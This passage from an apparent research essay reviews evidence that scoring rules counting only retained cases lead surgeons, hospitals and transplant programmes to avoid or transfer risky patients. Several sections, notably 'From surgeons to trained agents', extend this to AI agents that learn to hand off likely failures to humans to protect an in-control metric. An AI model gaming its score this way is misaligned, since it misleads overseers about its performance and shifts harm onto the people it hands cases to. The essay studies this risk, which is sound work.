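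The study then estimated what happened to heart-attack patients in the year after admission. Here "sicker" means that the patient had also been in hospital during the year before the heart attack, which was true of 29% of them. The ranges come from the two assumed starting dates, and angioplasty is a procedure that opens a blocked artery from inside:

| Estimated effect of report cards | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
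| --- | --- | --- |
| Had a bypass | +0.8 to +1.4 points | −0.1 to +0.2 points |
| Had an angioplasty | −1.7 to −1.0 points | −1.7 to −1.5 points |
| Hospital spending | +2.9% to +3.3% | +5.2% to +6.2% |
| Back in hospital with heart failure | −0.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Back in hospital with another heart attack | −0.2 to −0.1 points | +0.4 points |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 points | +0.4 to +0.8 points |

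All of the extra bypasses went to healthier patients, who benefited little. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and did considerably worse. The rise of 2.1 percentage points in heart failure is large, given that only 9.4% of all heart-attack patients returned to the hospital with it in 1994. The estimates for death are much less certain, and the increase among sicker patients is statistically significant for only one of the two starting dates.

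Dranove and colleagues also ran the same analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. Among these patients, the group the report cards covered, report cards appeared to cut deaths within a year by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. In the same Medicare records, the wider group of patients who might have needed surgery did no better on average, and the sickest of them did worse.

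### How far to trust the estimates

The study depends on two assumptions. The first is that nothing besides report cards made heart care in New York and Pennsylvania change differently from care in other states. This is a strong assumption with only two report-card states. Dranove and colleagues tested it by giving the two states their own time trend and, separately, by comparing them only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The harm to sicker patients still appeared in both tests, but the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant in either.

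The second assumption is that heart-attack patients are a relevant group of people who might need a bypass, and that report cards did not change who was in that group. The rate of heart attacks didn't change with the report cards, which is reassuring. But one regression suggests that heart-attack patients in the two states became about 3% sicker relative to those elsewhere, which would make outcomes look somewhat worse for reasons unrelated to surgeons.

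The size of the harm is also a little puzzling. Sicker patients lost at most 1.7 angioplasties per hundred people and hardly any bypasses, yet there were 2.1 more cases of heart failure per hundred. Even if each lost angioplasty would have prevented one heart failure readmission, that wouldn't explain the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues point to longer delays before treatment and to other changes in practice that their data don't show. That could be right, but then refusing to operate is only part of what they measured. They also stress that they studied at most the first four years of the programmes and that the long-run effects could be better.

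### What surgeons said

In 1995 Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons, and published the results as *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients who needed a bypass.

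These answers are evidence of motive, which billing records can't provide. But most of the respondents disliked the report card, and 79% named inadequate risk adjustment as one of its main limitations, so they had some reason to emphasise its harms. Reports of being less willing to treat risky patients also don't show how many were turned away. The cardiologists' answers help because they describe other people's behaviour, but cardiologists weren't neutral about the card either.

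Leivaditis and colleagues describe a survey in New York that comes closer to an experiment. Surgeons compared two high-risk patients with the same operative risk. One needed a bypass, which the state reported, and the other needed repair of an acute aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), which it didn't report. Sixty-six percent of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. The score may explain this directly, but the patients also differ in their risk without surgery. An acute dissection often kills quickly if untreated, so q is probably higher for the dissection even though p is equal, and a surgeon thinking only of the patients might prefer that operation too.

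### The case that report cards worked

New York's own figures look very good. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) covers all 57,187 patients discharged from the state's hospitals after isolated bypass surgery between 1989 and 1992. The death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78% over that period. Patients' recorded severity rose, so the risk-adjusted rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

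Severity would probably have fallen if surgeons had been turning away the sickest patients. But hospitals supply the risk data themselves, and 53% of the doctors in the Pennsylvania survey considered such data unreliable. More thorough recording would make patients look sicker even if the patients were the same. Dranove and colleagues used spending in the previous year, which is much harder to influence in this way. Both findings could also be true, because New York's patients could have become sicker over time while becoming healthier relative to patients elsewhere.

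*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) raises a second objection to the selection story. It examines whether elderly New Yorkers were losing access to surgery. The share who went to another state for a bypass fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, and heart-attack patients in New York became more likely to get one. Deaths within thirty days of a bypass fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationwide. This is good evidence against a general refusal to operate, but weaker evidence about the sickest patients, since Dranove and colleagues also found more bypasses overall and the increase went entirely to healthier people.

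It isn't clear that publication caused the fall in deaths, either. Massachusetts had no statewide report card, but Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) found in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* that its risk-adjusted death rate still fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994. They judged this comparable to New York's improvement, and found that unadjusted Medicare trends were similar across the country. This is hard to reconcile with the gap that Peterson and colleagues report, but the years and methods differ enough that neither paper refutes the other.

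Report cards can do good in ways that don't depend on the average death rate. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, Cutler, Huckman and Landrum used New York data from 1991 to 1999 and found that hospitals with poor scores lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and later improved their risk-adjusted mortality. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-care foundation, describes a study of New York's records from 1989 to 2002 that found surgeons with poor results were more likely to leave the profession, but found no real evidence that patients used the ratings to choose a hospital.

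Some refusals also send patients to hospitals better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues found that heart-attack patients within each hospital became more alike in severity, and that teaching hospitals took on sicker ones. Among bypass patients, severity fell by nearly a fifth at other hospitals and stayed about the same at teaching hospitals. If teaching hospitals are better at hard cases, which the study assumes but doesn't test, then a weaker hospital that declines such a patient is doing something like a warranted handoff, though its motive may still be to protect its score.

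Whether hospitals or individual surgeons are scored could affect how often surgeons avoid risky patients. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that a hospital-level score may encourage surgeons to pass difficult patients to the colleague best suited to treat them, because the whole hospital benefits. Scoring each surgeon may instead encourage all of them to avoid such patients.

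### Angioplasty, and a change in what New York counted

Later research has mostly studied angioplasty, for which states began publishing death rates at different times. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare heart-attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published death rates, with patients in seven nearby states that didn't. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others. Among patients in cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock (when the heart can't pump enough blood), the rates were 41.5% and 46.7%.

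Massachusetts began publishing during the study, so its rates before and after can be compared. Its overall angioplasty rate hardly changed, from 40.6% to 41.1%, while the rate in non-reporting states rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. For patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the rate stayed at about 44% in Massachusetts but rose from 36.6% to 44.8% in the non-reporting states. If publication had an effect in Massachusetts, it was to stop doctors from adopting the procedure more widely, which could be seen only by comparison with other states.

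Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths between reporting and non-reporting states. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012) raises the possibility that some of the missing procedures were futile or unnecessary, in which case public reporting helped patients. But a real harm could also be too small to detect. If five patients in a hundred miss an angioplasty, and missing it raises each one's risk of death by five percentage points, the overall death rate rises by only 0.25 points.

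Deaths among treated patients are even less informative. *Is There a Link Between Public Reporting and PCI Outcomes?* (American College of Cardiology, 2015) summarises a registry study in which angioplasty patients in states with public reporting had similar predicted risks to patients elsewhere but died less often. Better care could explain that result, but so could doctors avoiding patients with risks that the risk model doesn't include.

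A better test is to change the score and see whether behaviour changes too, as one could do with an AI system's attribution window. New York changed its score in 2006, when it stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock because it worried that doctors were avoiding them. The exclusion began as a trial and became permanent in 2008. Two teams studied the change and reached rather different conclusions.

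McCabe and colleagues compared New York with California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey, using records of 45,977 shock patients, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). Pharmacy Times reported that angioplasty became 28% more likely in New York after the reporting change, compared with 9% in the other states. One would expect this difference if the score had been discouraging doctors from performing the procedure.

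Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan. New York's angioplasty rate rose from 31.1% before the change to 40.7% after 2008, while Michigan's rose from 41.2% to 57.8% without any change in the rules. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. New York's increase therefore looks like part of a general trend, and its doctors were still performing angioplasty on a smaller share of shock patients than doctors elsewhere. The two teams seem to disagree because they compared different hospitals and patients, and the most direct test of the score's effect remains unresolved.

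The exemption for shock patients may have given doctors a new way to shape the record. It defined shock strictly, and doctors could show that a patient met the definition by passing a catheter into the right side of the heart, among other ways. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* notes that use of this test on shock patients rose significantly after the exemption, even though its use in heart attacks generally had been falling. Doctors may have had medical reasons, but the pattern is consistent with an effort to exclude patients from the record. This suggests that anyone who exempts certain failures from a score should check whether the exempt category grows.

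Doctors may also have feared a penalty that barely existed. Healio (2017) reported on an analysis of New York's data, which found that adding shock patients back in did not significantly change the risk-adjusted death rates of hospitals or doctors. This suggests that risk adjustment worked reasonably well, at least for this group. Doctors may still avoid risky patients under a fair score if they don't believe it is fair.

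Leivaditis and colleagues, reviewing work up to 2026, conclude that public reporting has modestly improved some outcomes and that risk aversion is its most consistently documented side effect. Their narrative review didn't formally grade the studies, so it can't establish how large the side effect is. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, a 2017 review, also finds that risk aversion occurs, but its list of possible consequences includes avoiding futile operations and sending patients to more capable doctors. The problem may fade. *The Inverted Circuit* (2026) reports that New York's early shift towards low-risk patients took nearly a decade, and much better risk models, to reverse.

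### From surgeons to trained agents

The hospital evidence makes it fairly likely that people avoid some risky cases when a score counts only the cases they take, but the effects are modest. In New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients as a group became a few percent healthier, whereas the pure score-maximiser in the model by Wang and colleagues would operate on only one type of patient.

Surgeons have many reasons not to refuse every risky patient. They care about their patients, they earn money by operating, and the cardiologists who refer patients to them would soon complain. An agent trained on an in-control metric has none of these restraints unless its designers include them in the reward or it learned them in earlier training.

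Surgeons also can't learn much from the score by trial and error. At New York's 1992 death rate, a surgeon who does 200 bypasses a year sees five or six deaths, far too few to work out which kinds of patient to refuse. An agent that goes through a million simulated trials with the same failure rate sees almost 28,000 failures, and could pick up patterns that no surgeon would notice. But a surgeon can read in the rules that a patient she declines won't count, while an agent that learns only from reward has to try giving up a case to discover this.

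Of the three reasons that Dranove and colleagues give, private knowledge applies most easily to AI, since a system may have internal signs of trouble that its evaluators can't see. Taking easy cases to hide weak performance matters if developers use the score to choose between versions of a system. Fear of a noisy score mostly doesn't apply, because a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises its average reward, so noise alone gives it no reason to avoid risky cases. All three reasons explain why providers might select patients even when scores are adjusted for risk. A plain in-control metric has no such adjustment, so an agent can improve its score just by handing over the cases that anyone could see are dangerous.

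The largest difference is timing, since a surgeon declines a patient before operating, while a car hands the wheel to its driver during the drive. Hospitals sometimes transfer patients after admitting them, which is closer to what the car does.

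## Patients and prisoners moved before a death is counted

In-hospital mortality, the share of a hospital's patients who die before they leave, works much like an in-control metric. If a patient leaves for home, a nursing home or another hospital and dies there the next day, the first hospital still counts him as having left alive. Discharging or transferring a patient is closer to an AI's handoff than a surgeon's refusal to operate is, because the hospital has already been treating him and often has a good idea of how he is doing, but this is still evidence by analogy.

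The main alternative is 30-day mortality, which counts a death anywhere within thirty days of admission. The clock starts when the patient arrives, so a hospital can't shorten it by discharging him early. Here is how each measure treats the first hospital, assuming the 30-day measure assigns every patient to the hospital that first admitted him:

| What happens to the patient | In-hospital mortality | 30-day mortality |
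| --- | --- | --- |
| Dies in the hospital on day 12 | counted | counted |
| Moves to another hospital on day 10, dies there on day 12 | not counted | counted |
| Goes home on day 10, dies on day 25 | not counted | counted |
| Dies in the hospital on day 40 | counted | not counted |

In-hospital mortality can mislead even if nobody tries to influence it, because hospitals differ in how soon they discharge patients and how many they transfer. Strategic deference by an AI system would be comparable only to hospitals moving patients to improve their mortality figures. The evidence that differences in discharge and transfer bias the measure is much better than the evidence about whether hospitals act on this motive.

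### The same hospitals on both measures

Drye, Normand and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of hospital risk-standardized mortality rates*, calculated both measures for the same US hospitals, using Medicare patients admitted between 2004 and 2006:

| | Heart attack | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | 718,508 | 1,315,845 | 1,415,237 |
| Hospitals | 3,135 | 4,209 | 4,498 |
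| Hospitals' average length of stay (days) | 2.3 to 13.7 | 3.5 to 11.9 | 3.8 to 14.8 |
| 30-day rate minus in-hospital rate (average) | 5.3 points | 6.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Hospitals whose performance class changed | 257 (8.2%) | 456 (10.8%) | 662 (14.7%) |

The gap between the two rates varied a good deal from hospital to hospital, which affected comparisons between them. Hospitals that kept patients longer had higher in-hospital death rates for all three conditions. About one hospital in seven got a different rating for its pneumonia care depending on which measure was used.

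The gap also varies in intensive care. *Hospital Factors Associated With Discharge Bias in ICU Performance Measurement* calls it "discharge bias" and measures it among 43,830 patients at 134 Pennsylvania hospitals in 2008. The average death rate was 9.6% in hospital and 12.7% at thirty days, but the bias at individual hospitals ranged from −1.3 to 6.6 percentage points. It can be negative because some patients die in hospital after day 30. Large hospitals had less bias, so measuring in-hospital mortality put them at a disadvantage compared with small ones.

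The choice of measure matters more when many patients die outside hospital. *Comparing hospital mortality*, a 2012 Norwegian study, includes a measure that counts deaths within 30 days, in or out of hospital, and divides each death among the hospitals that treated the patient. For hip fractures, the death rate was 7.6% on this measure and 3.6% when only deaths in hospital were counted, so roughly half of the deaths happened outside hospital. Hospitals' ranks on the two measures had a correlation of 0.66 for hip fractures, compared with 0.90 for heart attacks and 0.91 for strokes.

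### Patients on ventilators

American hospitals can send a patient who needs weeks on a ventilator to a long-term acute care hospital, which specialises in such cases. About 69% of ventilated patients sent there die within a year, but the first hospital records them all as survivors.

In *The Implications of Long-Term Acute Care Hospital Transfer Practices*, Hall, Willis and colleagues (2012) studied transfers to long-term acute care hospitals from 137 academic and affiliated hospitals. An average of 534 patients per hospital had spent more than 96 hours on a ventilator. Each hospital had a mortality index, which is its actual deaths divided by the number that a risk model predicts. They estimate that a hospital would lower its index from 0.97 to 0.83 by raising its transfer rate from 2% (the 25th percentile) to 26% (the 75th).

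That is a large improvement to get from transferring patients, which Hall and colleagues note has no proven benefit for them. It doesn't prove that hospitals transfer patients for this reason. Long-term hospitals are common in some regions and rare in others, and Hall and colleagues think location is probably the biggest influence on transfer rates. Hospitals also save money and free up beds by transferring these patients.

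A rough calculation also suggests that hospitals weren't picking out the patients closest to death. If transferred patients would have been as likely as everyone else to die in hospital had they stayed, raising the share transferred from 2% to 26% would cut in-hospital deaths by about a quarter. If hospitals moved the patients most likely to die, the cut would be bigger. The estimated fall in the index is only 14%, so the patients who moved were probably more stable than average. The calculation compares different hospitals rather than following any one hospital over time, so it is only suggestive.

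Small changes in practice can also shift measured mortality. Hall and colleagues cite a simulation by Kahn and colleagues with 131,618 intensive-care admissions, in which transferring an extra 2% of patients to other hospitals improved the ratio of actual to expected deaths by 0.10. Vasilevskis and colleagues, whom they also cite, modelled 35 intensive-care units in California and found a much smaller effect, 0.021 for each 1% change in discharge practice. Both studies model how the ratio would change, and neither shows that anyone exploited it.

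Over decades, the same bias can make medicine seem to improve faster than it has. *Changes in hospital mortality for United States intensive care unit admissions* reports that in-hospital deaths among American intensive-care patients fell by 35% between 1988 and 2012. It attributes the fall partly to better care, but says changes in where patients go after discharge may also be responsible.

### Does publishing the score change where patients go?

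Finding out why hospitals transfer patients requires looking at what changes when the hospitals start being scored. In 1992 a programme called Cleveland Health Quality Choice began collecting data to publish risk-adjusted death rates for local hospitals. Clough, Kay and colleagues (1993), in *Mortality of patients transferred to a tertiary care hospital*, suspected that this would lead to "quality-improvement transfers", in which a hospital improves its statistics by moving a patient who seems likely to die. They counted transfers to the Cleveland Clinic, a large referral hospital where they worked. Transfers from the 29 other hospitals in the programme rose by 40% in one year, from 824 to 1,155, while transfers from hospitals outside the programme rose by 0.9%.

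The timing fits the theory, but the death rate among transferred patients fits it less well. If hospitals had started sending away people they expected to die, that rate should have risen. Instead it fell from 11.7% to 10.0%, and the extra 331 patients brought only about 19 extra deaths. Perhaps the Clinic saved some of these patients, or perhaps hospitals under scrutiny became more cautious about moderately ill patients. The contrast between the two groups of hospitals may also be overstated. Total transfers to the Clinic grew by 10%, about as much as in 1990, so if beds were short, patients from the programme's hospitals may have displaced patients from other hospitals.

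Clough and colleagues think the transferred patients were probably better off at the Clinic. If so, the transfers helped them whatever the motive, much as an AI system's handoff to a human can be both strategic and warranted. But the transfers raised the Clinic's own death rate. Over four years, transferred patients made up 10.9% of its admissions and 29.0% of its deaths.

Later results from Cleveland look worse. *Published reports of in-hospital deaths for certain conditions*, a summary by the US health-care research agency AHRQ, describes a study by David Baker and colleagues of Medicare patients with six conditions between 1991 and 1997. In-hospital mortality fell for four of the six, by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points. But deaths soon after discharge rose for five of the six, by 1.4 to 3.8 points, so 30-day mortality stayed fairly flat, though for stroke it rose by 4.3 points. Anyone reading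 only the published in-hospital rates would have thought care had improved markedly.

Hospitals could produce this pattern by discharging dying patients to protect their scores, or by shortening everybody's stay to save money, as American hospitals were doing throughout the 1990s. Clough, Engler and colleagues (2002), in *Lack of Relationship Between the Cleveland Health Quality Choice Project*, compared in-hospital death rates in Cleveland with those in the rest of Ohio and concluded that the programme didn't cause the decline. If so, it probably didn't move the deaths outside hospitals either.

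California, which published in-hospital death rates for intensive-care patients from 2007 to 2012, provides a better comparison. *Effect of public reporting on intensive care unit discharge destination and outcomes* (Reineck, Le and colleagues, 2015) compared California with states that didn't publish such rates, using data on 936,063 Medicare patients at 646 hospitals. Relative to the trend in those states, the odds that a Californian patient was moved to another acute hospital were 8% higher in the first year of reporting and 43% higher in the second. If 3% of patients had been moved before reporting began (an invented figure), a 43% rise in the odds would take that to about 4.2%.

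This is the strongest evidence that a published score changed where hospitals sent patients, though it comes from a single state. It is less clear that hospitals were trying to move patients who were likely to die. Hospitals with that aim could also have sent more patients to nursing homes and rehabilitation centres, but the odds of such post-acute care fell by 6% in the second year. In-hospital mortality didn't change significantly, but this is little evidence either way, because a patient who moves to a second Californian hospital and dies there still counts as an in-hospital death in California. The 30-day mortality rate didn't change significantly either, so the extra transfers had no detectable effect on survival.

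Some evidence also counts against widespread shifting of deaths. Mohr, Zebrowski and colleagues (2020), in *Inpatient hospital performance is associated with post-discharge sepsis mortality*, followed Medicare sepsis patients for 180 days after they left hospital. Hospitals with high in-hospital death rates tended to have high death rates after discharge too. If hospitals got low in-hospital death rates mainly by discharging people who were about to die, those hospitals should instead have had high death rates after discharge. Some shifting could still occur, but differences in care, or in how ill the patients were, seem to outweigh it.

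### Deaths just after day 30

A hospital can't escape a 30-day measure by discharging a patient, but it could keep a dying patient on life support until day 31. If many did so, there would be a dip in deaths just before day 30 and a pile just after, similar to the pile of handoffs one would expect just outside an attribution window. (The hospital would be postponing the death and not passing it to anyone else.)

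In *Using a National Representative Sample*, Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) checked whether death rates rose between days 26 to 30 after surgery and days 31 to 35. They used 1,725,291 surgical cases at 158 US hospitals from 2010 and 2011. No hospital had a statistically significant increase, and they concluded there was no evidence of manipulation.

The test was probably too weak to detect a rise in the death rate at any hospital. Qiu and colleagues describe calculating a death rate for each day and then comparing the two periods at each hospital with a rank test, which uses only the order of the numbers. If that means comparing five daily rates with five others, there are 252 possible ways to assign the ranks, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Because they were testing 158 hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less. So the test could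 have missed a hospital whose death rate was higher on all five later days than on any of the earlier days.

Their chart of survival at all the hospitals combined is more informative, and it shows no visible drop around day 30. But the data include only deaths in the hospital where the surgery took place, and the incentive was modest, since Qiu and colleagues describe using the 30-day measure in hospital payment as a future possibility. They also report that Hua and colleagues found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30 among bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, where the 30-day death rate was public. These results make large-scale bunching unlikely, at least for surgery, but both studies could easily have missed bunching at a few hospitals.

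A window can miss many deaths even without any bunching. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* uses a national Japanese database to study seven cancer operations. The share of surgery-related deaths that came within thirty days ranged from 38.7% after removal of the oesophagus to 53.3% after removal of the right side of the colon. Capturing 90% of these deaths would take a window of 120 to 150 days.

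### Patients removed from transplant lists

Transplant programmes look after patients for months or years while they wait for an organ. In 2007 the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced a rule that judged programmes on how many patients and transplanted organs survived for a year after surgery. Programmes that fell short could lose Medicare funding. A patient who died without a transplant didn't affect the survival figure. Removing a patient from the waiting list therefore resembles transfer, because the programme gives up someone already in its care. It also resembles selection, because it happens before the operation that starts the count.

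In *Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity*, Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues (2016) studied 90,765 people waiting for livers at 102 centres between 2002 and 2012. Removals of patients for being too sick rose by 16% when the rule took effect, then kept rising by 3% a quarter. According to UMass Medical School (2016), where Dolgin was a doctoral student, centres removed 4,300 patients between mid-2007 and 2012, compared with 2,311 in the previous five years.

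The sudden jump is better evidence of the rule's influence than the long rise that followed. Many things could gradually increase removals over five years, but fewer would increase them suddenly just as the rule came in. Still, the rule was national, so there were no unaffected programmes to compare with.

More removals aren't necessarily bad, because livers are scarce and one that doesn't go to a very sick patient can go to somebody with a better chance. David Goldberg, a transplant physician quoted in KFF Health News' *Study Suggests Federal Standard May Be Thwarting Some Transplant Patients*, suggests that centres may have been trying to choose the best candidates. But if they had been choosing better, survival after transplant should have improved, and Dolgin and colleagues found that the rule had no significant effect on deaths within a year. Hillel Tobias, who directed New York University's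 liver transplant service, described the pressure on programmes more bluntly: "if your numbers go down you're going to get canned".

CMS has since relaxed its thresholds, and in September 2018 it proposed leaving most oversight of outcomes to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), according to the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care. The OPTN's own performance reviews also relied on one-year survival after transplant. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021) replaced that measure with four. These include a programme's rate of accepting organ offers and its pre-transplant mortality, which counts deaths even after a patient has left the waiting list. A programme comes under review if its pre-transplant death rate is probably more than 1.75 times what a risk model predicts.

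According to The Alliance, an organ-donation group, earlier tracking of waiting-list deaths stopped sixty days after patients were removed from the list, whereas the new measure follows most patients to the end of a two-year period. The measure took effect in July 2024, according to UNOS's *Pre-implementation notice*, and the first reviews covered people on the list from January 2022.

A programme now gains much less by removing somebody who is about to die. It could still keep the death out of its count by never listing the patient, because the count begins at registration, or by transferring the patient to another programme, which ends the count. The measure also depends on somebody finding out that a former patient has died. Masotti's *Implications for Changes in US Federal Death Record Databases* describes how the OPTN supplements programmes' reports with Social Security death records,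 which it has had to verify independently since the government restricted public access to them in 2011.

Ross-Driscoll, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Association of a new waitlist mortality metric with likelihood of delisting*, hypothesized that kidney patients would face a higher risk of removal from the waitlist after the new measure was approved. They expected this because earlier transplant rules had backfired.

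### "Off the Department's count"

Hospital statistics almost never record why somebody moved a patient, but in one case from New York's jails an email gives evidence of the motive. In September 2022 Elmore Robert Pondexter, a 59-year-old man held on Rikers Island, suffered a cardiac arrest. Louis Molina, who ran the city's Department of Correction, learned that Pondexter was close to death and emailed staff to "make sure we do what we can" so that he was "off the department's count". Hours later Pondexter received a compassionate release, came off life support and died in hospital. The department didn't count the death as one in custody, announce it or notify the Board of Correction, which oversees the jails. The New York Times obtained the email, and *NYC Jail Chief Sought Ill Man's Release To Limit Rikers Death Count*, from the news digest Crime and Justice News, summarises the newspaper's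 report.

The department was under pressure over deaths at the time. In a December letter, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) wrote that the city's jails had their highest death count in more than a decade.

In its defense, the department told News 12 (*Death count of those lost in DOC custody remains topic of contention*) that "count" is a technical term and that people come off the count so they can be with their families without officers present. The department also can't grant a compassionate release itself, as the Queens Daily Eagle's *Rikers detainee dies shortly after being granted compassionate release* notes, and the jails' health service did receive a report of the death.

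Both accounts could be true. The email is direct evidence that an official wanted a dying man off the count, which none of the hospital studies have, but it doesn't show why he wanted that. One case also doesn't show how common such releases are, although City & State (2023) reports that other deaths may have gone undocumented in the same way. The release probably didn't affect whether Pondexter lived (in the notation used for handoffs, p and q were both close to 1), so it changed little besides the record, except perhaps for his family. If it did any harm, it was by keeping the death from the people whose job was to investigate it.

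Federal reporting rules already cover prisoners who are released because of a medical condition shortly before they die. According to NYN Media (2023), a death is reportable if the person, "absent the medical condition, would have been in prison" at the time. Under that test, it doesn't matter how many hours before the death the prisoner was released.

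## Experiments in which people delegate to avoid blame

Hospitals have many reasons to transfer a patient, so even good data leave the motive uncertain. In a laboratory, experimenters can keep a decision the same and change only whether anybody can punish the person who makes it. If people pass the decision on more often when they could be punished for it, the threat of punishment is very probably the reason. Most of these experiments involve people delegating to other people, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Some newer ones examine how observers divide blame between a person and a machine.

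### Dividing twenty points

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, ran an experiment that removed the usual reasons to delegate, such as the other person's skill or spare time. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with one player A, one player B and two Cs. Each group had 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). A fair division gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave A and B 9 each and the Cs 1 each.

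A could choose the fair division, choose the unfair one, or leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards one of the Cs, drawn at random, could spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players, split however C liked. The Cs decided in advance what they would do in each situation. Here is how many points they took, on average, when the division was unfair:

| Who chose the unfair division | Taken from A | Taken from B |
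| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating let A avoid more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair result. This corresponds to an f of about 0.3 in the theory above, where f is the fraction of failures after a handoff that still count against the agent.

That discount made delegating the most profitable option for A. Delegating earned A 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. If the Cs had taken 4.27 points from A no matter who made the unfair choice, delegating would have earned A only about 4.75 points, and A would have had almost nothing to gain from it.

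Other students played the same game without the punishment stage, and 6 of the 35 As (17%) delegated. With punishment, 20 of 36 did (56%). The groups were small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Delegation didn't hurt the Cs, though. When punishment was possible, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair division if A had to decide, and 39% if A could delegate, because Bs were unfair about as often as As. Many As were presumably protecting themselves, but they were passing the choice to somebody no worse than they were. (Unfairness in this game is also a profitable choice and not a mistake, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a failure that an AI system predicts and can't prevent.)

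Bartling and Fischbacher also had some students play ten rounds, with new groups each time. The A players delegated in 53% of cases in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five, while the C players continued to punish mainly whoever had made the choice. Of these experiments, this one most resembles training, but only loosely, because the students had read the rules and could work out beforehand that delegating might benefit them.

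### Who can take the blame

In another version, A could delegate only to a die, which would pick the unfair division 40% of the time, as often as the Bs had. When the die picked the unfair division, the Cs took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the blame on A, but by much less than delegating to a person did. Fewer As delegated to the die than to B (39% against 56%), although that difference could be due to chance.

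Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a simple measure of responsibility. Let u be the chance of an unfair division that observers expect before A moves, and b the chance they expect once B has the choice. If B then chooses the unfair division, the chance has risen from u to 1, and each player is responsible for the part of the rise that their own move caused. A's share is

(b − u) / (1 − u)

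or zero if b is no larger than u. B gets the rest. A separate group of students mostly guessed that As and Bs would behave alike, which makes A's share only about 2%. This measure accounts for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based on outcomes and 29% for one based on intentions. They tested it only on their own games.

If people judge machines in the same way, they will be lenient about bad handoffs. In the theory section's example of the dozing driver, the car triples the risk of a crash by handing over, from 10% to 30%. If the driver crashes, and observers treat the crash as something he did and not as bad luck, the car's share of responsibility is only 0.2/0.9, or 22%, and the driver's is 78%.

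People can shift blame even to someone who cannot prevent the harm. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, ran a similar game in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair divisions. People who acted selfishly through the intermediary still received less punishment, and earned more, than people who did so directly. The intermediary received more punishment than if the first player had made the choice. This extra punishment did not occur when the intermediary could only press a button to start a random draw. A driver who gets the wheel one second before a crash is in much the same position as the intermediary who had to choose, since he has control but no good option.

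Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients about the division. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair divisions that the spokesperson announced. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the news. The finding limits the earlier result but doesn't contradict it, because the spokesperson didn't choose the division.

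### Delegating when nobody can punish

Six A players delegated even though nobody could punish them and delegating lowered their expected payment, since B might choose the fair division. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these players wanted the larger payment without feeling greedy.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) studied this motive in three experiments. People repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Unlike in Zurich, delegating left recipients worse off. They got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

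That result may not hold when people can choose whether to delegate. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people had that choice, and those who kept the decision shared less than the agents did. Perhaps the most selfish people don't mind being selfish in person. Whether delegation does harm depends a good deal on who delegates and to whom.

Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham (2016) separated fear of blame from the discomfort of feeling responsible. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes an experiment in which participants imagined booking a hotel from a list of unappealing ones, either for themselves or for their boss. They were more likely to pass the choice to someone else if the boss would know who had made the booking, which suggests they feared blame. But even if the boss would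 never know, they delegated more often than when booking for themselves. Across several kinds of decision, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it affected someone else.

A trained AI system doesn't need either motive to defer strategically, and people's dislike of blame is not evidence that the system dislikes it too. The experiments do show that people change what they delegate when someone changes how blame is assigned.

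### Whether people look for somebody competent

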